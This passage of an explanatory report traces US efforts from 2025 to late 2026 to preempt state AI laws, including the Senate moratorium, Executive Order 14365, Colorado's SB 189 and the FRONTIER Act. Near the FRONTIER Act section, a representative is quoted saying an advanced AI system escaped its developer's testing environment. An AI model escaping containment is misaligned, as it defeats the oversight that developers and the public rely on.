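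The parliamentarian accepted this approach on June 21, according to Broadband Breakfast, and confirmed the advice on June 27 after Cruz revised the text. Between those dates, his committee also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" (Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025)).

Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much broadband funding the moratorium put at risk. BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, already had about $42 billion for the states. Cruz's committee called the pause "voluntary" because only states that took a share of the new $500 million would have to comply (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*). Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely read the text as affecting the whole program.

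Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* explains that the Commerce Department had already committed the older broadband money to the states, but the new text let the department take that money back from a state that accepted any of the new funding and then broke the pause. A state could avoid the risk by refusing the new money, so Cruz was right that the pause was voluntary. But the new money averaged less than $10 million per state, and a state that accepted it would have risked losing a broadband grant many times larger.

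The voluntary version also did little about the companies' main complaint, the patchwork of state laws, because California and New York could have refused the money and kept theirs.

### The case for the moratorium

On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter supporting the moratorium. No AI developer signed the letter, whose national signatories included the Meat Institute and the Independent Petroleum Association of America. Most of the other signatories were local chambers of commerce.

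The letter began with the patchwork argument. The groups wrote that even states without AI rules would suffer, because companies would build one national product that complied with other states' rules. This objection is more about strict laws than differing ones. If companies all built to the strictest state's rules, they would in effect face a single standard, and its cost would depend on how strict it was.

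The groups then made the benefit claim, citing estimates that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030 and that 91% of small and medium businesses using AI expected it to increase their revenue. They wrote that this growth would "only be possible" with a consistent national standard. That is a very strong obstruction claim, and neither figure supports it. The first covers the whole world, most of which American states do not regulate, and the second describes businesses that were already using AI. The moratorium itself would not have created a national standard, although the groups hoped it would give Congress time to write one.

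The best evidence from the moratorium's supporters was that 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. Those owners may have been missing out on benefits. But the figure came from a September 2024 report, before Colorado's main AI law took effect, and the owners' legal concerns could just as easily have been about copyright or customers' privacy. In March 2025 the Chamber had told the White House that 98% of small businesses used some kind of AI tool, so the two figures must use different definitions of an AI tool.

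The groups did not mention China, but Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee promised in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that the provision would help the United States "beat China in the AI race". In the same release, Cruz called the provision a "reasonable investment in American innovation and jobs". Of the release's 11 statements from supporters, five used the word "patchwork", and six mentioned competition with China or America's position in the world. Only the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, mentioned health care, as one of several industries that AI was transforming.

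Officials and executives made similar arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws" and was essential to national security, The Dallas Express reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May that complying with 50 sets of regulation was "very difficult to imagine" (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

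The libertarian magazine *Reason* published a fuller version of the abundance argument in an essay that Libertarian Guide reposted as *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move*. The essay described a Houston health system that used AI to reschedule patients likely to miss appointments, software that finds early signs of cancer in colonoscopies, and satellite monitoring of deforestation. It called these innovations "incredibly fragile" and warned that a maze of state rules would leave only the largest laboratories able to operate.

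These benefits are specific and valuable, unlike most of those in the industry's letters. But all three projects already existed, and the essayist did not identify a state law that had delayed any of them. One example of a hospital that had delayed using such a tool because of a state AI law would have made the argument much stronger.

### Neil Chilson and the Abundance Institute

Other supporters argued that the public would lose little protection. One of the most active was Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who leads AI policy work at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that Lichfield calls libertarian. According to his official biography, *About Neil* (2025), he works there to create conditions in which new technologies can "perpetually expand widespread human prosperity". Kevin Frazier, who also argued for the moratorium in *Reason*, is a senior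 fellow at the institute, according to the byline of an op-ed he wrote with its chief executive, Chris Koopman.

Little is publicly known about who funds the institute. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, an entry in a database of connections among influential people, calls it "Koch-backed", referring to the family behind Koch Industries, but gives no amounts. Chilson previously worked at Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. His career fits the LittleSis description but is not evidence of who funds his current employer.

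Chilson was answering a May 19 letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), in which more than 140 organizations claimed that a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. In passages that Lichfield quotes, Chilson replied that such a company would probably still face civil and perhaps criminal liability in most states, and that civil rights and privacy laws would be "completely unaffected". He wrote that the moratorium might affect some rules requiring companies to tell customers they are speaking to an AI, but that states could save these rules by rewriting them to cover all similar systems.

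He was right about liability, and the organizations had exaggerated, but he went too far on privacy. Many state privacy laws give people rights specifically against automated profiling, and the moratorium would probably have blocked those parts. Rewriting a law in general terms also works much better for disclosure rules like these than for safety rules. A legislature can easily require every customer service system to identify itself, but it would struggle to write a general version of the RAISE Act, because ordinary software doesn't need tests for whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

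Like a16z in 2024, Chilson addressed the safety side of the weighing claim. If existing laws already cover the harms, even a small gain from removing AI-specific laws would justify the moratorium. The table sorts the supporters' statements described above.

| Supporter | Benefits promised | Patchwork argument | China or US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups | Growth, revenue, jobs | Yes | No |
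| Ted Cruz and his committee | Innovation, investment, jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Howard Lutnick | None | Yes | National security |
| Sam Altman | None | Yes | No |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Growth and productivity, including in health care | In part | Yes |
| *Reason* essay | Cancer detection, patient care, climate data | Yes | No |
| Neil Chilson | None | No | No |

### The case against it

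Much of the opposition came from state officials of both parties. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators from all 50 states did the same in early June. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the legislators. They objected that the moratorium would halt laws on consumer transparency and artists' rights and stop states from responding to new problems as the technology developed.

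Seventeen Republican governors also opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Cruz's own state, Texas, had just enacted a sweeping AI law, and The Texas Tribune (2025) expected that law to jeopardize the state's share of the new money.

Child-safety groups described specific injuries. Common Sense Media (2025) and three other groups led a coalition of 77 organizations against the House text. Brown and O'Brien quote a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Garcia wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". States also wanted rules that would prevent such injuries. Chilson could reply that Garcia's lawsuit rested on general law and would have continued, but a lawsuit comes after the injury.

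For a senator from Tennessee, the House moratorium was a problem because it might preempt the state's 2024 ELVIS Act. The act gives performers rights over imitations of their voices, including those made with AI, and Nashville's country music industry had championed it. Cantwell's summary described the moratorium as only "possibly" preempting laws of this kind.

Many conservatives distrusted the companies that would benefit from the moratorium. The activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to attack it as "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, agreed that America needed to beat China but thought conservatives had "different prescriptions" for doing so. Thierer told the Associated Press that hostility to Big Tech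 was "the differentiating factor".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He believed that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that nobody could predict its effects over ten. He argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Amodei accepted an unusually strong claim about AI's benefits but drew the opposite conclusion from the industry's, because the faster AI improves, the riskier it is to ban new rules for a decade.

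Other opponents also cited AI's potential benefits when they argued for state laws. The 140 organizations wrote that people would "only reap the benefits of AI" if they had a reason to trust it. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only at the end of a list that began with rents and civil rights. A conservative op-ed on Fox News cited Vice President Vance's hope that AI would bring workers higher wages and better benefits, and argued that this was nearly impossible unless the states acted.

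Opponents also claimed that the public was on their side. In *The AI law moratorium isn't dead yet*, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, wrote that Congress would be defying "four in five Americans" if it revived the ban, but he did not give the question behind that figure. Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, believed the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security". Someone could agree with that and still want Congress, rather than the states, to write the rules. The 2024 joint poll on SB 1047 tested that choice more directly, but only among Californians. More voters wanted the state to lead if Congress did not act than wanted only federal rules.

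### The five-year compromise

Sen. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. The Texas Tribune named Sens. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, also Republicans, among its most ardent opponents. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so these four and all the Democrats would have 51 votes if they voted together to remove the provision. Without Blackburn they would have 50, not enough to pass an amendment.

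Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new version, which the Congressional Record (2025) reproduces in full. It shortened the pause from ten years to five and listed examples of "generally applicable" laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

These exemptions protected a law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Opponents quickly attacked this condition as a loophole. A state that writes a law because AI can clone voices will usually place most of the burden on AI, so a company could argue that the exemption did not apply. The ELVIS Act might have survived that argument, because it covers imitations of a voice however someone makes them. But a court would have had to decide, so a vote for the moratorium would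 have meant Blackburn putting her own state's law in doubt.

The compromise also kept the link to broadband money. Democrats proposed amendments to protect the existing grants (Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins*, 2025). Cantwell called the new text "Section 230 on steroids", comparing it to the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*).

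Blackburn abandoned the agreement within about a day. She said in a statement that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). On the evening of June 30 she joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole provision.

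### Why was the vote 99 to 1?

Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" if the other side had not backed out, and that Trump had called it "terrific". He blamed China, California's governor and left-wing groups for its failure, but did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise, said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual votes.

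Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. Before the vote, she argued that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI imitations of performers, while the states had protected children and entertainers. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

The tally therefore greatly overstates opposition to the idea. Once the moratorium's author had given up, his allies gained nothing by defending it, and a vote to keep it would have put them on record against their own governors. Cruz had reasons to exaggerate how close he came to winning, but Steyer, who opposed him, also said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive hours earlier. The Senate was probably close to evenly divided on the five-year version while the agreement lasted.

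Several opponents also accepted preemption in principle. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), a release from her office, Blackburn argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organized the state legislators' letter, saw room for debate on preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. After the vote, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that preemption would be appropriate if the federal rules were strong and state attorneys general could enforce them.

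Supporters of the moratorium said its defeat would hurt innovation. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, told Axios that innovation would be "buried under a patchwork of red tape" and that China would benefit (*How advocates killed the AI moratorium*, 2025). Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said the failure left startups in an "impossible environment for innovation". Neither named a treatment or service that the defeat would delay.

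### Did the abundance argument fail to persuade?

The Senate rejected the moratorium but not the claim that AI would bring benefits. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, spoke of the "incredible promise of AI" in his statement thanking Blackburn for defending the states. Cantwell wanted a federal framework that would speed up American leadership in AI.

The claim that state laws obstruct useful AI was harder to defend, largely because the moratorium was so broad. Some state AI laws could plausibly slow the spread of a useful product. Colorado's law, for example, would have required companies that used AI in hiring to take precautions against discrimination. But a law against cloning a singer's voice, or one that lets the victim of a sexual deepfake sue, seems unlikely to delay a medicine. Supporters had written the moratorium to cover all these laws, so opponents naturally talked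 about the ones that were easiest to defend.

Cruz's concessions are the best evidence of what mattered to the senators whose votes he needed. He halved the length of the pause and tried to exempt laws protecting children and artists, accepting that some protections were worth keeping even if they burdened AI somewhat. At least for Blackburn, specific harms and the states' right to deal with them while Congress did nothing outweighed the abundance argument. The threat to broadband grants and distrust of large technology companies made the moratorium even harder to support.

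Most supporters of the moratorium mainly cited the patchwork of state laws and competition with China, not the abundance argument, and many Republicans may have gone along because the provision was in the president's bill. A moratorium limited to frontier safety laws would have been a better test of the abundance argument, because it would have left the ELVIS Act and the deepfake laws alone. Senators would then have had to weigh the benefits that safety laws might delay against the catastrophes those laws might prevent. Neither Cruz nor Blackburn mentioned catastrophic risks in their speeches before the vote.

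## How did the push to override state laws continue after the Senate vote?

Supporters of preemption tried again within five months of the Senate's 99–1 vote. In November 2025, President Trump called for one federal AI standard, and his allies in Congress tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this military policy bill every year, so legislators often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone.

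The defense bill was in one way a harder route than the budget bill because it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats would have had to accept the ban. State officials also organized quickly. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a filing by a privacy group in Washington, lists an October letter from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a November 24 letter from 300 state policymakers, and a November 25 letter from 36 attorneys general. By December 3, Republicans had dropped the ban. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), the lawyer Kevin Moriarty called the attempt "even-less-successful" than the moratorium.

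### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so everything in it depended on a court, an agency or Congress doing something further. According to the text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave these instructions:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
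- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to deny states on that list part of the remaining money in BEAD, the federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
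- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its existing ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.
- Two of Trump's advisers had to draft legislation for Congress.

The broadband condition covered only "non-deployment funds", roughly what is left once a state has paid for its networks. Like Cruz, Trump was counting on states to give up their AI laws to keep broadband money, but he acted without a vote in Congress. He applied the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and a state could argue that Congress had recently refused to impose a similar one. A state could also keep its law and forgo the money, as under Cruz's plan.

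Trump wrote that his policies had already brought "tremendous benefits to the American people", but did not name any. He complained that 50 sets of rules burdened startups, that some state laws forced companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that others regulated business outside the state. He also wrote that the United States was in a race for AI supremacy. His warning that state laws "threaten to stymie innovation" was a version of the obstruction claim, but he did not compare the lost innovation with any harm the laws might prevent.

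Blackburn had abandoned the Senate compromise partly over children's safety, so in the order Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on that subject. Their proposal also had to leave in place rules on states' own use of AI and most rules on data centers. These exemptions applied only to the draft legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

### Colorado's new law

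The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026, and its first visible action came in Colorado, according to LexBlog. Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, was due to take effect on June 30.

In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act. PYMNTS reports that xAI argued the law violated free speech by making developers promote the state's views, "racial justice in particular". The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It claimed that the law denied people equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate by protected characteristics and by letting them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). LawFuel describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

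On April 27, a federal magistrate judge granted a joint motion to temporarily bar Colorado from enforcing the law, without ruling on whether it was constitutional. The legislature then quickly passed a replacement, SB 189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14 (McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026)).

The new law takes effect in January 2027. It drops the old law's duty of care and mandatory risk assessments for companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), people can still get an explanation after an adverse decision, correct inaccurate data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider some decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and a company may get 60 days to fix a violation first.

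This is the best evidence that the executive order displaced a state law, but the lawsuit probably affected the timing of SB 189 more than its content. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) explains that the bill followed several years of negotiation, during which technology companies warned that they might avoid doing business in Colorado. Polis also needed little persuading. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that he had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, although Colorado's attorney general opposed it.

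The abundance argument played only a small part here. The lawsuits concerned speech and equal protection, and the companies warned of harm to Colorado. The state's old law was also one of the better targets for an obstruction claim, because it would have imposed duties on many ordinary employers and lenders that used AI, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly bind a few very large developers.

### The FTC's proposed statement

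The FTC proposed its policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. It said AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, and cited Colorado's AI Act as a state law that appeared to require such distortion (FTC, 2026). Polis had signed the replacement for that law seven weeks earlier.

A policy statement explains how an agency interprets a law, and it does not bind states or courts. The FTC Act also offers little basis for preemption. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* points out that the Act does not expressly override state law and leaves room for states to regulate consumer protection. The remaining basis would be a conflict between a state law and the Act.

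Moriarty found no such conflict even with Colorado's original law. A company could have followed it and told customers so without deceiving anyone. The FTC could still argue that the state law was an obstacle to the purposes of the FTC Act, but courts have narrowed that kind of argument. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had called the theory "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty added that the FTC never identified a state law that conflicted with the FTC Act.

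Critics with very different outlooks agreed on the legal point. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, told the FTC that companies can usually comply with both state AI laws and the FTC Act. A group of state attorneys general objected to the premise that AI models are "inherently neutral and reliable" unless a state interferes with them (State Attorneys General (2026)).

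EPIC argued that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that a company would be more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring those laws than by obeying them. It also challenged the claim that state laws are an obstruction. States considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, but more than 80% failed to advance, and most dealt with narrow uses of AI. EPIC added that clear duties can make development less risky, because companies know what the law requires.

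These figures are a useful correction to the industry's habit of citing the number of bills, as OpenAI did in 2025. EPIC offered weaker evidence when it noted that California has among the most AI laws of any state and is still home to most of the country's AI companies. That is a good answer to the warning that companies would leave, but they might stay and still develop products more slowly. California's frontier law was also less than a year old.

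### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump had ordered. The four-page document is not binding and has not displaced any state law. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that it was not attached to any bill and predicted that anything like it would be extremely hard to pass in Congress.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as their zoning powers and rules on their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, or penalize developers when other people used their models to break the law.

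The ban on regulating development would cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The White House did not propose equivalent duties for developers. On frontier models, it asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand the models and plan for potential concerns, in consultation with the developers. It also opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. This was close to what Google had requested in 2025.

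Governor Newsom's office replied that Trump was again trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe" (Daily Herald).

The White House wrote that workers must share in AI-driven growth, and it asked Congress to fund AI tools for small businesses, expand training and protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers. These measures might spread AI's benefits more widely, but Congress could pass all of them without overriding any state laws.

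### How the coalition letters changed

Campaigners continued the push with two letters to Congress. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, led the first on January 28, 2026, with 42 other organizations. The second came four days after the White House released its framework and had 32 signatories, 28 of them from organizations that had signed the first. Americans for Tax Reform, the Consumer Technology Association and the Abundance Institute signed both.

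In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), the groups asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws for a limited period while it wrote a national framework. They stressed that they did not want to leave AI unregulated. Their tone was more modest than that of the business groups that had supported the moratorium in June 2025, but their request differed less in substance than in tone. The moratorium would also have been temporary, and its supporters had hoped Congress would use the time to write a national standard. The January signatories did not suggest how long preemption should last or propose any new duties for developers.

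The January signatories also put more emphasis on affordability. In 2025 the business groups had cited forecasts of global growth, but now the signatories warned that companies would raise consumer prices to cover the cost of complying with different state laws. This is a more concrete version of the claim that state laws obstruct abundance, because compliance costs can be measured, although the letter gave no estimate. The warning is plausible for a law like Colorado's original act but much less so for SB 53, because a safety plan costs very little compared with the revenue of a company large enough to have to publish one.

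The groups made one new argument, that if a few large states in effect set national rules, people elsewhere live under laws written by legislators they did not elect. Either a strict or a lenient federal statute would solve this problem.

The March letter, published by Independent Women (2026), came much closer to the full abundance argument. The signatories wrote that millions of Americans were already using AI to improve education, cut healthcare costs and speed up science. They praised Trump's framework for letting "all Americans" benefit and warned that inconsistent state policies would restrict useful technology to "a fortunate few". They blamed a "fear-based narrative" in state legislatures for keeping people from using AI.

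The letter did not explain how state safety laws would make AI's benefits less equal. If compliance were expensive, prices might rise and poorer users might lose access, but the signatories gave no example. The benefits they described arrived while states were passing AI laws, so those laws cannot have prevented them. The signatories could still argue that the benefits would have been larger without the laws, but they would need evidence from a particular law or product.

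By March the word "temporary" had disappeared, and the signatories asked for a consistent national standard without mentioning a time limit. Legislators were the first to combine temporary preemption with substantial federal duties, in a June bill.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4 to get comments before introducing a bill. They argued in a joint op-ed that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties" (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

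The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, federal law would have required frontier developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, much as California and New York do. The draft also authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing center that would oversee independent audits of developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The maximum penalty was $1 million a day (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

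This was a much better offer to the states than the moratorium. It would have replaced their frontier safety laws with rules of similar strength and added audits, which California had dropped from SB 53. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labor, and civil society groups.

Safety advocates liked the duties but disliked the preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had organized state legislators against the moratorium, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

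### Federal limits on model releases

That same month, the federal government restricted AI models more severely than any state had. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Trump had also signed an order in June for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that it amounted to licensing in practice.

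These actions are hard to reconcile with a "minimally burdensome" standard. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 19 days, whereas neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act bars a company from releasing a model. a16z had warned that SB 1047 could cause this kind of sudden loss, but it happened without any state law.

The government may have had good security reasons. If so, it had decided that the danger outweighed the benefits people would miss in the meantime, which means that weighing the two does not always favor release. The administration could still argue that only the federal government should make such decisions because it has the intelligence agencies, but that would not show that federal restrictions delay fewer benefits than state ones.

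### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a narrower bill. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, took up the parts of the June draft about catastrophic risk. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
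- A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Organizations licensed by the government would also assess whether its safety measures were good enough.

Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. This puts a version of the weighing claim into law. Someone would have to estimate a model's benefits and compare them with its dangers, which the industry's letters had almost never done.

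However, the definition would let a developer skip some safeguards that are worth more than they cost. Suppose that a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and had a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $50 billion, so the benefits would outweigh the risk. The developer could then meet the standard without adopting a $1 billion safeguard that would halve the chance of disaster and so reduce the expected harm by $25 billion. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in the final version of SB 1047, would probably require that safeguard, because courts usually ask whether an extra precaution is worth its cost. Federal officials could fix this by setting stricter minimum requirements under the bill.

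The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says this would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That limit might have prevented a repeat of the June withdrawals, unless the government gave a different reason for acting.

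In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. This limit was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium and would leave most state laws on deepfakes, hiring or chatbots in place. State attorneys general would help enforce parts of the federal law, as Colorado's Phil Weiser had wanted.

But the preemption in the FRONTIER Act was permanent. ARI objected that it would take effect immediately, while the market for licensed assessors, which was part of the federal system, would take years to develop. States could not add protections during those years. ARI also worried that courts might read the clause too broadly and apply it to state laws that protect patients and consumers.

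The sponsors promised little abundance. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they talked about innovation, American leadership and a single standard, but did not name a cure or a cheaper service. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". She was arguing for preemption while rejecting, at least for this bill, the claim that guardrails obstruct innovation.

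The table compares the main federal proposals.

| Proposal | How long it would override state laws | Federal safety duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No limit stated | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three years | Disclosure, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanently | Disclosure, incident reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders |
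| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | No limit reported, but only weaker state laws | More incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's version, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can act without going to court first, and the developer can challenge the order afterwards.

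Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium partly because it lacked a federal plan. The new draft contained one, so Anthropic was not reversing its position by supporting the draft, but critics could fairly ask whether the plan was strong enough to justify overriding state laws.

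OpenAI also encouraged state legislatures to pass matching laws. Its policy chief called this "reverse federalism", because a national standard would come from the states instead of Congress. Governor Hochul had already made New York's RAISE Act similar to California's SB 53, so a developer could prepare much of the same material for both states.

This strategy undermines the claim that only Congress can end the patchwork. It also suggests that OpenAI no longer considered a law like SB 53 a serious obstacle, although in March 2025 it had asked the federal government for relief from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI had an interest in which law states copied, because if they all copied a disclosure law, fewer might pass something stricter. Illinois showed the limits of this approach in July 2026, when it added a requirement for annual audits.

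State legislators, meanwhile, mostly got what they wanted by continuing to pass laws. New York enacted the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump signed his order, and Illinois acted while Congress was discussing preemption. EPIC defended letting states act first, because they could try different rules and Congress could learn from the results. That approach works well when mistakes are small and visible, but it is less reassuring for rare catastrophes, because several years without a disaster would be little evidence of which state had the best law.

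### The position in early December 2026

Congress has not preempted any state AI law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require developers to report more kinds of incidents, and to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement.

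Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would protect the states' role but would not end the patchwork of state laws, since developers would still have to follow any that were stricter. Industry groups that wanted a single standard would have less reason to support it than to support the July bill.

It is also unclear who in Congress will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation has more than two dozen members. Democrats will still be short of 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto a bill that left strict state laws in place. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors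 will have to reintroduce it.

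## What did AI super PACs tell voters, and did their candidates win?

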